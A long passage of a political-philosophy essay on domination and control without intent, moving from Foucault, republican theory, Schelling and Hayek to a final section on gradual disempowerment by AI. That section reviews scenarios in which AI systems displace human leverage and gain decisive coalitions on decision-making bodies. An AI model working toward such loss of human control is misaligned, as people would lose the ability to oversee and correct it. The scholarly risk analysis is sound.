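Fraser (1981), in *Foucault on Modern Power*, asks on what grounds Foucault calls for resistance to domination. She admires his historical work, including his account of the Panopticon, a prison designed by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in which backlit cells surround a central watchtower. Prisoners cannot tell when a guard is looking, so they learn to watch themselves. In her view, Foucault showed that modern power works more through everyday practices like this than through commands. But he described such power in words like "domination" and "subjugation" while claiming to set aside the question of whether it is legitimate.

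Foucault sometimes said that he used those words neutrally, as a military analyst would. Fraser points out that a military analyst can usually say who is fighting whom, which Foucault declines to do. She adds that an analysis of a battle gives nobody a reason to join either side. She looks in his work for a new standard of right and wrong and finds none. The obvious complaint about the Panopticon is that it violates the prisoners' dignity and autonomy, but these ideals are closely related to the liberal ones that Foucault treats as instruments of domination. She also thinks he uses "power" for too many things. He applies it both to rules that let people communicate by excluding some ways of speaking, which are harmless and probably unavoidable, and to coercing people to get information about them, which is harmful and avoidable.

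Freyenhagen (2026), in *A minimum of domination*, replies that Foucault stated his standard openly. In a January 1984 interview, Foucault said that every society has power relations and that the task is to conduct them with as little domination as possible. Freyenhagen places these relations on a continuum according to how far people can resist and how easily they could change places. Students can contest a mark or file a complaint, and their assessments of a lecturer may affect the lecturer's career, so the relationship is unequal but not completely fixed. A wife in the eighteenth or nineteenth century could be unfaithful, extract money from her husband or refuse him sex. Foucault still called her dominated, because none of this ever reversed the relationship.

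This answers the charge that Foucault had no standard, but it does not explain why domination is bad. Freyenhagen argues that the demand for such a foundation rests on too narrow an idea of philosophy. That may satisfy readers who already dislike being stuck at the bottom of a fixed relationship, but it offers no argument against the view that a fixed hierarchy is good for everyone.

Freyenhagen also separates states of domination from what Foucault called effects of domination. As Freyenhagen reads him, such effects often arise when people accept a relationship as fixed, which makes it harder to change. Suppose the company in the ranking town removes the penalty for quitting without telling anyone. Workers still believe that quitting would ruin them, as it once would have, so nobody quits and nobody discovers that the penalty is gone. The rate stays at five per thousand.

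### Domination by the market

Interviewed by Polychroniou in *Dismantling Domination*, the political theorist William Clare Roberts argues that, for Karl Marx, what was new about capitalism was that capitalists depend on the market just as workers do. Marx thought many radicals of his day missed this when they saw the capitalist as a monopolist and the government as his enforcer. People who do not act as the market requires lose their place to others who do. If a mill owner cuts the working day to ten hours, his costs rise, and a rival with a twelve-hour day undersells him and takes his customers. Everyone's livelihood depends on the decisions of many other people, which nobody can predict or control. Roberts calls this impersonal domination.

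The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two parallels with slavery in this reading. A slave's own judgement about what to do counts for little, because the master's will overrides it, and the need to make a profit overrides a producer's judgement in the same way. The slave also has no means of contesting the master's decisions. A producer can challenge competitors by selling something better or cheaper, but this is exactly what the market rewards, so it leaves the market's hold intact. (Friedrich Hayek, by contrast, saw the market's impersonality as a protection against power.)

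A related argument comes from the nineteenth-century American labour movement. A worker can turn down any particular boss, but if a few people own all the land and tools, she cannot turn down every boss. Before she signs a contract, no employer has power over her, yet she is already unfree in an important way. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch calls this structural domination. *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* explains that writers generally use the phrase for arbitrary power that arises from social or economic processes beyond any individual's control, which does not necessarily mean that the structure itself dominates anyone. A slave owner's power is structural in this sense because the law creates it, but the owner still holds that power.

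The encyclopedia lists the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis among the critics of Roberts's reading. Vrousalis treats exploitation as a way of getting rich by dominating other people. On that view, it seems odd to say that the market dominates the mill owner as well as his workers, because the owner profits from the relationship. He may go bankrupt, but until then he decides who works and for how long, and he keeps the proceeds. Saying that everyone is dominated risks hiding the fact that some people benefit from the domination of others.

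Roberts can answer part of this objection, since he says that the market transforms other forms of domination, not that it replaces them. *Impersonal Domination in Marx's Capital* likewise separates the capitalist class's domination of workers from the market's own impersonal domination. Once the two are separated, the objection is much weaker against the claim that markets constrain owners, but it still counts against using the word "domination" for both. The market limits what the mill owner can do with his power, but it helps put the worker under someone else's power, and a theory of domination should distinguish these situations.

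### Norms that decide whose word counts

*Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020) begins with a man carrying a gun in a park. If being able to interfere with people is enough for domination, he seems to dominate everyone he could shoot, including a sunbather who has not seen him. If he dominates people only once he points the gun, domination is no different from interference, and republicans must give up their main idea. Pettit's requirement that a dominator be aware of the power narrows the group he dominates, but Gädeke thinks it does not solve the puzzle.

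Gädeke solves this by looking at the society around the park. She imagines one in which people regard a woman's refusal of sex as part of flirting and courts almost never convict anyone of rape. A man there can assault a woman and get away with it even if she is trained in self-defence and someone calls the police. In a society that treats women as equals, an attacker's power disappears as soon as someone arrives who can stop him. Gädeke reserves "domination" for power that survives such changes because norms and practices support it. If the sexist society also tolerated the mugging of women, the man in the park would dominate the women he had noticed but not the men, because other people would punish him for robbing men.

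The most relevant case for control without intent is that of a woman in this society who avoids men altogether. She works on a helpdesk for women and lives in a community of women, so no man is in a position to interfere with her. Pettit would say that she is only at risk of domination. Gädeke says she is already dominated, because she keeps encountering messages about what her sexuality is for, in advertisements, films and remarks in the street, and has no authority to answer them. Gädeke calls this systemic domination. It has no particular dominator, but Gädeke denies that the system has any power beyond the people acting within it. The domination comes from countless people who repeat the norms in their everyday behaviour, most of whom will never meet the woman.

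Hasan (2021), in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, goes further and argues that institutions themselves dominate people, as slavery dominates the slave and labour law the worker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that individuals as such never dominate anyone. He objects that the rival view, on which structures only help agents to dominate, puts a slaveholder in the same category as a bandit who has only a gun, even though the slaveholder has the law and the whole of society behind him.

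Gädeke's theory also explains this contrast without denying that slaveholders dominate slaves. Hasan's version has trouble with the delivery co-operatives that Muldoon and Raekstad describe. If labour law dominated couriers, we might expect it to dominate both those who own and manage their own business and those who work for a corporation in the same city. Hasan could reasonably reply that owning the business gives a courier a different position in law, but that reply relies heavily on the relationship between courier and owner.

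Structural accounts are most convincing where there is no plausible master. The philosopher Sharon Krause recalls her mother telling her to take smaller, more ladylike steps. The mother was under the same norm as her daughter, and it is hard to name anyone who was using it to rule them both, although a republican could say that people dominate women through norms like this one.

### Rule by nobody

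The political theorist Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy rule by nobody. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she warned that rule by nobody is not the same as no rule and can be one of the cruellest forms of rule. In *On Violence* (1970), she argued that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, rule by nobody is the most tyrannical of all, because there is no one left to ask for an account. Where everyone is equally powerless, she wrote, people live under "a tyranny without a tyrant". Her conclusion is almost the opposite of the agent-only view, which holds that a complaint needs someone who could respond to it.

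Suppose a clerk refuses a widow her pension because a form is missing. His supervisor agrees that this is absurd but has to apply the regulations. The department that wrote them says it was following a statute, and the legislators who passed the statute never imagined her case. Each of them gives a truthful answer, but she still has no pension. For Arendt, the widow's complaint is valid, and a large part of it is that nobody can respond to it.

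Arendt does not claim that the regulations themselves hold power. Elsewhere in *On Violence* she says that power belongs to people acting together, and she thinks bureaucracy deprives people of the ability to act. Lukes would also ask whether the supervisor really could not have made an exception. In an actual bureaucracy someone often can, if only a minister, so rule by nobody is usually a matter of degree. A practical measure would be the number of offices a person must go through to reach someone who can change the decision.

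### Warehouses and platforms

The economist Yanis Varoufakis has described warehouses and delivery firms in which "algo-bosses" have replaced human managers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his account, the software assigns workloads and sets its own efficiency standards. It cuts the paid hours of workers who fall short, or dismisses them, and they typically cannot contest this. The encyclopedia suggests that this may be a modern counterpart of mastery without a master.

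The warehouse alone is weak evidence for that description. A company bought the software and could switch it off, so Muldoon and Raekstad would blame the bosses. The structural case is stronger if competition prevents any firm from slowing the pace, so that a worker who left would find the same system at the next warehouse.

Republican writing on platforms often stops short of attributing power to structures themselves. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that algorithms on services such as Facebook and TikTok dominate users even without obstructing them, because the algorithms could shape what users do and think, and users have little or no power to push back. On this argument, the capacity is enough for domination, whether or not the algorithms have radicalised anyone. But the paper traces that capacity to the algorithms' creators, who use it at their discretion and for their own benefit.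 It therefore describes power held by companies, much like the power of Pettit's employer, who lets his staff speak freely.

The ranking town shows what a fully structural account of a platform would need. In that town, every platform ranks workers by completed contracts and none can afford to stop. A worker can leave any one platform but not all of them, as the labour movement argued about bosses. To apply Gädeke's theory, an investigator would also look at how people treat someone with a broken work record. If employers take the ranking as proof that she is unreliable, other workers warn each other not to end up like her, and nobody listens when she says her last employer was dangerous, she has lost standing as well as job offers. The software contributes to that loss, but the loss also depends on what many people do with the ranking, so replacing one company's managers would change very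 little.

### Is everyone always dominated?

Everybody lives under norms, laws and prices that they did not choose. If structures can dominate people, the coalition problem seems to take a new form, in which everyone is always dominated by the structures around them. Some philosophers call this general problem "cheap domination".

Gädeke answers with the example of language. Its rules constrain every speaker, but they also make communication possible, and they do not usually give some people standing at the expense of others. Anyone who speaks a language can help to change it. On her account, a structure dominates only if it systematically empowers some people and disempowers others. Hayward's requirement that a constraint be significant, unequal and open to remedy would exclude much the same things, such as bad weather and most rules of grammar.

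These restrictions work, but they are hard to reconcile with Roberts's claim about markets. If a structure dominates people only by ranking them unequally, it cannot dominate them merely by making them all depend on one another. Philosophers have a similar disagreement about two equally skilled gunslingers in a lawless place. Andreas Schmidt says that they dominate each other, since either could kill the other at any moment. Callum Zavos MacRae says that they do not, because domination was always a complaint about unequal status. On MacRae's view, the mill owner and his rival do not dominate each other, and the market dominates neither of them, although it may well help the owner dominate his workers.

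The employers' town satisfies Gädeke's and Hayward's restrictions if its hiring rules consistently give firms the upper hand over anyone who has quit. The town could change those rules, for instance by barring employers from asking about gaps in a work history. People there could be dominated even if no firm wanted it and the firms were neither a group agent nor a latent team. But this would be true whether the quitting rate stayed at five per thousand or varied between five and fifteen, so it does not show that the rules steer anyone.

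## The view that unplanned order is not control

Some theorists think it is a mistake to look for steering in the employers' town. They would class its hiring rules with languages, prices and footpaths across a field, which people produce together without planning them and which control nobody. The idea goes back at least to the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), he wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". In a passage reprinted by FEE, a free-market foundation, he compares the forms of society to winds of unknown origin. He adds that crowds seldom change course to follow the plan of a single "projector", meaning someone with a grand scheme.

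In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why deliberate action so often has consequences nobody anticipated. Often people do not know enough, or they wrongly assume that what worked before will work again. Some want an immediate result so badly that they ignore later ones, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Others act from values so strong that they never consider the consequences. Predictions can also change what they predict. Merton thought Marx's forecast of growing misery had encouraged workers to organise, which helped keep the forecast from coming true.

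The bakery owner who rejects applicants with gaps in their work history fits this account well. She does not know the other firms' rules, and she needs someone for Monday's early shift.

### Schelling's segregation model

The economist Thomas Schelling showed how far a collective result can differ from what the people producing it want. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he placed two kinds of people at random on a line or a board and let anyone who disliked their surroundings move. A board of sixteen squares can show how this works. In the left-hand grid below, X and O are the two kinds of people and the dots are empty homes.

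```
Start        End
X O . X      . O X X
O X O .      O O X X
. O X O      O O X .
X . O X      . O . X
```

A person's neighbours are the people in the surrounding squares, including the diagonal ones. Each person is content if at least half of their neighbours are of their own kind, so an even mix would suit everybody. Anyone else moves to the nearest empty home where this is true, or to the higher one if two are equally near. People take turns from left to right and top to bottom.

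The X in the top left corner has three neighbours, and only one is an X. It moves two squares to the right, where it will have two X and two O neighbours. The X in the second row has two X neighbours out of six, so it moves to the right-hand edge. An O beside it now has too few neighbours of its own kind and moves left. After three more moves everyone is content, with all the O's on the left and all the X's on the right. The share of people's neighbours who are of their own kind has risen from 42 to 70 per cent. Three of the six people who moved had been content until other people's moves changed their surroundings.

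Schelling's own trials were larger. He put 70 people of two kinds on a line, each wanting at least four of their eight nearest neighbours to be like them. Twenty-six were dissatisfied at first. After two rounds of moves, they had formed six solid clusters and 81.5 per cent of neighbours were alike, although alternating the two kinds would have satisfied everyone. On a board of 208 squares, the share of people with no neighbours of the other kind rose from about 10 per cent to about 40 per cent. The separation was slight when people wanted only about a third of their neighbours to be like them.

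In another trial, people wanted three neighbours of their own kind and did not care how many of the other kind lived nearby. They separated about as much as people who insisted on not being outnumbered. Schelling concluded that one usually cannot infer individuals' motives from the overall pattern. Segregation in a city therefore does not by itself show that its residents, or its rulers, want it.

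Schelling's model does not explain how any actual city became segregated. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a set of notes, praises it for showing that individual choices can produce outcomes nobody wants, but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of racial segregation in America. Hayward's history of federal mortgage insurance supports this. Schelling left organised discrimination and income differences out of the model, and thought that either might matter more than the individual choices he modelled.

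### Hayek on coercion

The economist Friedrich Hayek admired Ferguson's phrase and used the idea to defend markets. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he defines freedom as the absence of coercion. Coercion occurs when someone's actions "are made to serve another man's will" for that other person's purpose (quoted in Hamowy, *Hayek's Concept of Freedom*). The victim still chooses, but the coercer has arranged the alternatives so that the least painful one is what the coercer wants. Coercion requires both a threat of harm and an intention to bring about certain conduct.

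A market has no will, so on this definition it cannot coerce. Hayek applies this even to a man who takes an unpleasant job at a very low wage because his family may starve and only one person is willing to hire him. Hayek says that nobody has coerced the man, provided that whatever put him in this position was not aimed at making him do something in particular. In that case, Hayek holds, its effect on the man's freedom is no different from that of a fire or a flood.

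Hayek has good reason to care about intention. People can plan around circumstances that do not change, and physical circumstances, however harsh, do not maliciously frustrate anyone's aims. But someone who controls a victim's circumstances can change them again each time the victim finds a way out.

Hayek does allow that private owners sometimes coerce. In his example, people settle at an oasis assuming that they will always be able to buy water at a reasonable price. One spring dries up, and they must then do whatever the owner of the other spring demands. Hayek calls this a clear case of coercion. But the owner did not cause the first spring to dry up, just as the only willing employer did not cause the shortage of jobs. If the owner still coerces the settlers by exploiting their predicament, an employer can coerce a worker in the same way, even though nobody aimed at the worker's predicament.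 Hayek could answer that there is usually another employer, but he concedes that a threat of dismissal can be coercive when unemployment is acute, so his defence of markets depends on how many jobs there are.

The best reply to the comparison with floods is that people made the rules of the market and can change them. A hungry man outside a bakery goes without bread partly because a police officer would stop him taking a loaf. Hayek himself counts the state's threats of punishment as coercion, though he thinks general laws do little harm because people can plan around them. He also recommends some rule changes, such as requiring a monopolist to charge all customers the same price. Schelling adds that unregulated behaviour may not reflect what people want overall, because a person acting alone can change only their own place within the result. People who would never donate to the government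 may still vote for a tax that everyone has to pay.

This reply shows that legislators who know what a set of rules does to people, and leave it in place, bear some responsibility for the effects, but not that the market controls anyone. Lukes would say the power to change the rules belongs to the legislators. Roberts's claim that the market itself dominates people needs a further argument, as does the claim that it steers them.

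### Invisible hands

Defenders of markets who deny that unplanned order is control often add that it serves a purpose. Their usual image is Adam Smith's "invisible hand", in which traders who seek their own gain benefit everyone. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit analysed explanations of this type in 1978. Curren (1987) reports in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* that she distinguished two kinds. An aggregate explanation shows how many people's separate actions add up to a pattern, and her main example was Schelling's model. A functional-evolutionary explanation says that societies try out many arrangements and keep those that perform their roles best. For instance, the Hopi people's rain ceremonies might survive because they bring scattered members of the group together, whether or not they affect the rain.

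Only the evolutionary kind gives a pattern anything like a purpose. If the explanation of the Hopi ceremonies is right, they continue because of what they do for the group, whereas the X's and O's separate whether or not anyone benefits.

Curren doubts that such explanations are often right. They require the practice to benefit the society, and many practices do not. The practice may also have served some other purpose when it began. Finally, selection requires that rival practices disappeared because they worked less well, and nobody has shown this for rain ceremonies.

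Curren's example of a lasting pattern is the large number of murders in the United States committed with guns that investigators cannot trace to the killer. Fear of violence leads people to buy handguns and keep them at home. Burglars steal the guns, which are then used in more violence, and this causes more fear. The cycle sustains itself without doing the country any good, and he thinks legislation could easily break it.

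Ullmann-Margalit (1997), in *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason*, argues that conservatives who appeal to the invisible hand against social planners confuse two models of it. An aggregate model can show that an institution arose without a plan, but only an evolutionary model could show that it survived because it works well. *Two rhetorical strategies of laissez faire* similarly criticizes Smith and Hayek. Both saw social order as a product of how its parts interact, but they need a "black box", such as evolution or the hand of a deity, to derive a policy of leaving it alone.

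### Elster's demand for a mechanism

Marxists have often made the same kind of claim with a different beneficiary, arguing that schools or welfare payments persist because they serve capitalism. The Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen gave this kind of argument its most careful defence in 1978. He read Marx as saying, for example, that a society has a certain system of property because that system helps the society's productive powers grow.

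The Norwegian theorist Jon Elster objected that an effect cannot explain its own cause unless something connects them. His conditions for explaining a pattern by its function for some group come to this:

1. The pattern has a certain effect.
2. The effect benefits the group.
3. The people producing the pattern do not intend the effect.
4. The group does not recognise that the pattern produces the effect.
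5. The effect keeps the pattern going through a causal loop that passes through the group.

The first four conditions are fairly easy to meet. *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster* (2012), a blog post on his 1982 paper, quotes his term "weak functional paradigm" for the modest claim that patterns often have benefits like these. Writers skip the last condition. Competition between firms shows what would satisfy it. Suppose firms set their prices by various rules of thumb without knowing which is best. Firms with profitable rules grow and the others close, so after some years most surviving firms use profitable rules, even if no manager understands why they work.

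Elster complained that without a loop like that, the argument can fit any evidence. If a government acts against the interests of capitalists today, a Marxist can say that this protects capitalism in the long run.

Cohen replied that people can have good evidence for a functional explanation before they know the mechanism. Naturalists before Darwin could see that animals' features suited their ways of life, and reasonably think that the features existed because they were useful. Elster answered that a correlation might have another cause. Suppose that factory towns with many chapels have few strikes. Chapels may have spread because they kept workers quiet, or fast-growing towns may have attracted both preachers and newcomers who did not yet know one another well enough to organise.

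According to *Can Marxism be rescued?* in the London Review of Books, Cohen came to agree that Marx's explanations of this kind were indefensible, though he still thought Marx had offered them. Cohen's point about evidence seems sound, within limits. But anyone who says that an unplanned pattern controls people is claiming something about what keeps it in place, so Elster is right to ask for the mechanism here.

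### Development projects in Lesotho

The anthropologist James Ferguson provides a hard test case in *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990). He studied a rural development project that the World Bank and the Canadian government funded from the mid-1970s at Thaba-Tseka, in the mountains of Lesotho. Most rural households lived largely on the wages of men who worked in South African mines, but the project's planners treated the area as a backward farming economy that needed roads, better methods and access to markets.

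One aim was to get people to raise better cattle and sell more of them. But the miners kept cattle as a store of wealth for when they could no longer work, so they had little reason to sell. The livestock programme failed, as did most of the project's other agricultural work. The project's lasting results were a road to the capital and a new centre of local government, with offices, a police station and a prison.

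Ferguson argues that such projects regularly have two effects that their planners do not intend. They extend the reach of the state's officials, and they present poverty as a technical problem, so that questions about wages, land and South African rule are ignored. He denies that there was a conspiracy, but suggests that these effects may help explain why agencies keep funding projects that fail. By Elster's standard, that explanation still needs a mechanism through which the effects keep the funding going.

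He has a plausible explanation for the spread of the technical view of poverty. A development agency can act on a report that recommends fodder crops and a road, but it can do very little with one that attributes the region's poverty to how South African mines recruit and pay their workers. Reports of the first kind lead to projects and more work for the people who write them, so the technical view spreads even if everyone who holds it is sincere. This selection process does not depend on anyone benefiting from the public's ignorance.

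The growth of the state is less well supported as an explanation for why the projects continued. Officials in the capital may have welcomed the road and the police station, but they almost certainly noticed them, so if they sought more projects for that reason, they were expanding the state intentionally. Aid agencies also have budgets to spend, and might have repeated the failures even if no project had added a government office. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing failed projects that strengthened local government with failed projects that did not. If agencies and ministries renewed both equally often, the growth of the state was a by-product of the projects and not the reason they continued.

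### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Many people would judge Thaba-Tseka more simply, by the British cybernetician Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. Beer saw no point in saying that a system's purpose is to do something it constantly fails to do. He thought an analyst should begin with the observed results rather than the good intentions people attribute to the system. By this standard, the purpose of the project was to build a district headquarters.

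In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander criticized the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" in a post titled *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*. He pointed out that a cancer hospital which cures two-thirds of its patients does not have the purpose of curing exactly two-thirds and letting the others die. City buses emit carbon dioxide, but that is not their purpose. Systems fail because their tasks are hard or because opponents get in the way, and they have side effects that everyone involved regrets. Alexander also objected that people online often use the slogan to accuse someone of wanting a bad result without any evidence that they do.

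Beer's defenders replied that he was offering a starting point, not a definition. They also pointed to the word "constantly", arguing that if an institution produces the same bad result for decades, and the people in charge know about it and could change it, the result is some evidence of their priorities. This is a reasonable point about the people in charge, but it makes the slogan less useful for control without intent, because it brings back someone who knows and chooses.

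Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for both role functions and proper functions, which Castro and Restrepo (2025) separate in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*. A role function is what something contributes to a goal or to the behaviour of a larger system, whereas a proper function helps explain why the thing is there. Beer's slogan directs attention to a system's effects but does not show which of them explain its existence. *Institutions, functions, purposes* (2008) adds that the purposes in an institution usually belong to its participants and conflict with one another. For example, asking for the single purpose of a nineteenth-century railway would miss both that its owners used double-entry accounts to keep their money-handlers honest and that its workers won rules requiring more staff than the work needed.

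### What happens after a disturbance

One can often tell these cases apart by changing the result and seeing whether anything pushes it back. Suppose a new drug raises the hospital's cure rate from two-thirds to three-quarters. The doctors welcome the change and nothing pushes the rate back down, so the hospital was never steering towards two-thirds.

Suppose a benefits office rejects 40 per cent of claims. A charity starts helping people with the forms, and rejections fall to 25 per cent. Over the next year the office shortens its deadline, adds an interview and asks for an extra document, and rejections rise back to 40 per cent. No target appears in any memo, and there is a sensible reason for each change. An observer would still have good reason to think that something is keeping the rejection rate at 40 per cent, perhaps a fixed budget that leads managers to tighten the procedure whenever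 spending rises.

When something restores a pattern in this way, it looks like control, and the office also varies its means, as Marken requires of a controller. Hayek feared the same persistence from a human will. His definition may be enough to decide whether anyone has coerced the claimants, but not whether something is steering them.

Schelling's board can also recover from a disturbance, but only in the way the bathtub does. If someone moves the X in the bottom right corner to the empty home in the top left, all its neighbours will be O's, so on its next turn it will move back to the right-hand side. This restores the separation, but the X responded only to its own neighbours, not to the state of the whole board. Schelling notes that a large enough group moving together could establish itself on the other side and stay.

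Suppose the council in the employers' town bars firms from asking about gaps in a work history, and quitting rises from five per thousand to fifteen. If the rate stays at fifteen, the old rule was limiting workers without steering them towards any particular rate. But if firms demand longer references and larger uniform deposits until the rate returns to five, and find other ways to bring it back down after the council bans those too, it is much harder to attribute the result to unplanned order alone.

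## The view that people can lose control without anyone gaining it

Some writers on AI worry that people could gradually lose the ability to steer their societies because their institutions would stop responding to them. A town council might keep banning one hiring rule after another, for example, while its bans gradually stopped working. This could happen even if nobody took over, and it is usually called gradual disempowerment.

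The heated room described earlier shows how control can disappear without passing to anyone. With a strong heater (G = 19), a ten-degree cold spell cools the room by only half a degree. If the heater wears out until G is 1, the same cold spell cools the room by five degrees. When G reaches 0, the dial has no effect and the weather alone determines the room's temperature. A worn-out heater is a different problem from someone turning the dial down to 12, since a working heater would then keep the room near 12 in any weather.

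### Institutions that need people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made the best-known case for this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They start from the idea that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to run. People can influence institutions directly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also have leverage because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If AI systems can do that work better and more cheaply, this leverage disappears, and votes and purchases may lose influence too.

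A firm that needs workers has to offer wages and conditions that people will accept. Those workers then spend their wages, which gives other firms a reason to make what those workers want. If machines do the work, most of the income goes to whoever owns the machines. Jedlička (2026), who critiques the argument in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that on this account people would also lose their roles in economic decision-making.

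A government that relies on income tax benefits when its citizens are healthy, educated and employed. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, argues that a government funded mainly by AI would lose this incentive to look after people. The closest existing comparison is rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil. The paper names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most people in such states live in abject poverty. This poorly describes Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in politics. But that arguably makes them better examples, since they show that people can live comfortably without much influence. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though its government also kept taxing wages.

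Until recently, culture depended on people to make and pass on every song, sermon and news story. Ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out because too few people were left to spread them. Kulveit and colleagues expect large amounts of AI-generated content to weaken this check on harmful ideas, especially if some of that content exploits people's vulnerabilities.

Much of this is plausible, but the evidence is thin. A commenter on the forum LessWrong wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and named its material on rentier states as one of the few places that has them.

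Slavery is also a problem for the argument, because slaves had almost no influence over the plantation owners who needed their work. An institution's need for people gives them leverage only if they can withhold what it needs. Some groups also do well although few employers need their work. Many rich democracies carefully protect pensioners' incomes, because pensioners vote and because younger people have parents and expect to grow old. The argument therefore depends on the further claim that votes and laws would not protect people for long once institutions could do without their work. Kulveit and colleagues support this claim with an account of competition and of how institutions affect one another.

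### Why firms and governments might not hold back

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates the economic part of the argument with a manufacturer called Hammer Co. A technology company begins selling robots that make hammers far faster than people can, along with AI agents that can run the office. Suppose Hammer Co. has one rival, and each firm makes a profit of £1 million a year. A firm that automates alone will make £1.6 million and leave the other with £200,000. If both automate, the price of hammers falls and each makes £800,000. Whatever its rival does, each firm earns more by automating, so both do it and both end up with less than they started with. (People who buy hammers do benefit.)

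Roberts described similar pressure on the mill owner who would like to cut the working day. Kulveit and colleagues think states face it too, since a country that insists on human officials or officers may fall behind one that does not. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies risks by whether anyone intends the harm and, separately, by whether it comes from one agent or from the interactions of several. The Hammer Co. case would belong with unintended harms from interactions, because its managers intend to cut costs but do not intend people to lose their influence over the economy.

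The pressure could begin before AI can do whole jobs alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working without AI will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. Those teams might win because they are more efficient, even if their work no longer reflects the values of people working without AI.

A law that bound both hammer firms would remove the pressure on them, and they might support it, as Schelling's reluctant donors might vote for a tax. But the firms may have foreign rivals that the law doesn't bind, and people who have discussed *Gradual Disempowerment* disagree about how hard coordination is. On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, a commenter on the paper asked why the world is so prosperous if coordination is so difficult. That's a fair question, since coordination has sometimes worked. For example, no British mill owner could easily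 cut the working day alone, but in 1847 Parliament limited it to ten hours for women and young people in textile mills. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the workers got this law while mill owners still needed their labour.

### When the usual remedies fail together

People who lose out in one area of life usually look to another for help. Workers with falling wages can vote for a minimum wage, and citizens with an unresponsive government can strike or go to the press. Gradual disempowerment is much more likely if these remedies weaken at the same time.

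Suppose the largest employer in the hypothetical town replaces its staff with AI. The council now gets most of its money from a tax on the company's data centre, so it listens closely to the company's views on planning and schools. The local newspaper, once funded by subscriptions from people with wages, now depends on the company's advertising, and AI writes most of its stories. Former workers who want the council to act have less money to campaign, no work to withhold and a newspaper with little reason to cover them. The town could probably reverse any one of these changes if its other institutions still worked as before.

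*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the decline begins with culture, because culture shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state. Distorted values lead to bad politics, then weak regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI and distorts culture further. The paper says that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and damaged trust in institutions. This is a strong claim, and it depends on how large the measured effects of social media feeds are. In the town, though, the trouble started with jobs, so the argument can hold even if the decline doesn't begin with culture.

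### Christiano, Critch and Kasirzadeh

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an earlier version of this view in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He worried that AI would make it much easier to achieve the goals people can measure, but not the ones they can't. Police might reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crime, and an investor's wealth might grow on paper while her actual control over resources shrank. People would fix the measures for a while, but eventually they would no longer understand events well enough to do so. Christiano called this going out with a whimper, and *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* treats the work of Kulveit and colleagues as further grounds for his prediction.

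Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) is closer to the story of Hammer Co. In it, companies hand more and more of their management to AI and come to trade mainly with one another, until they are using up things people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. Stopping any one company would make little difference, because others would take over its business. Critch calls such a process robust and "agent-agnostic", meaning that it leads to much the same result whichever agents take part. Steinbeck's tractor driver similarly told the farmer that another driver would soon replace him.

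In a 2025 account that Jedlička summarises, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different ending, in which many less severe harms gradually weaken a society's resilience. Her "perfect storm" scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights, which together set off a chain of failures from which society cannot recover. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, describe a state that AI governs effectively but without democratic participation. Someone might still control such a state, whereas nobody controls a society that has collapsed.

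### Measuring the loss

Slow changes are easy to miss, so several researchers have looked for ways to measure them. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions. They model decision-making in terms of decisive coalitions. Textbooks usually define a group as decisive if whatever its members agree on becomes the outcome, regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves.

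Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They identify three ways AI could reduce human agency: fewer people may take part in decisions, AI systems may join the groups that decide, or AI may choose which options reach the people deciding.

Suppose a board of five people regulates job platforms in the hypothetical town and decides by majority vote. Any three members can pass a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions. Each member belongs to six of them, so no member has more power than another.

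Now two members retire, and the town abolishes their seats because software does their work. Moon and Boudreaux call this route human disenfranchisement. Any two of the remaining three members can carry a decision, so there are three minimal coalitions. If the cuts continue until only the chair is left, the only coalition is the chair alone.

Alternatively, the town gives the two empty seats to AI systems, which is AI enfranchisement. There are still ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one consists entirely of people, so the people can outvote the AI systems only if all three agree. If both AI seats run the same model and always vote alike, they need only one person's vote to win. Once a third seat goes to AI, the AI systems have a majority, and the two remaining people can't win a vote without AI support.

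| Board | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | People only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Three people | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three people, two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Two people, three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

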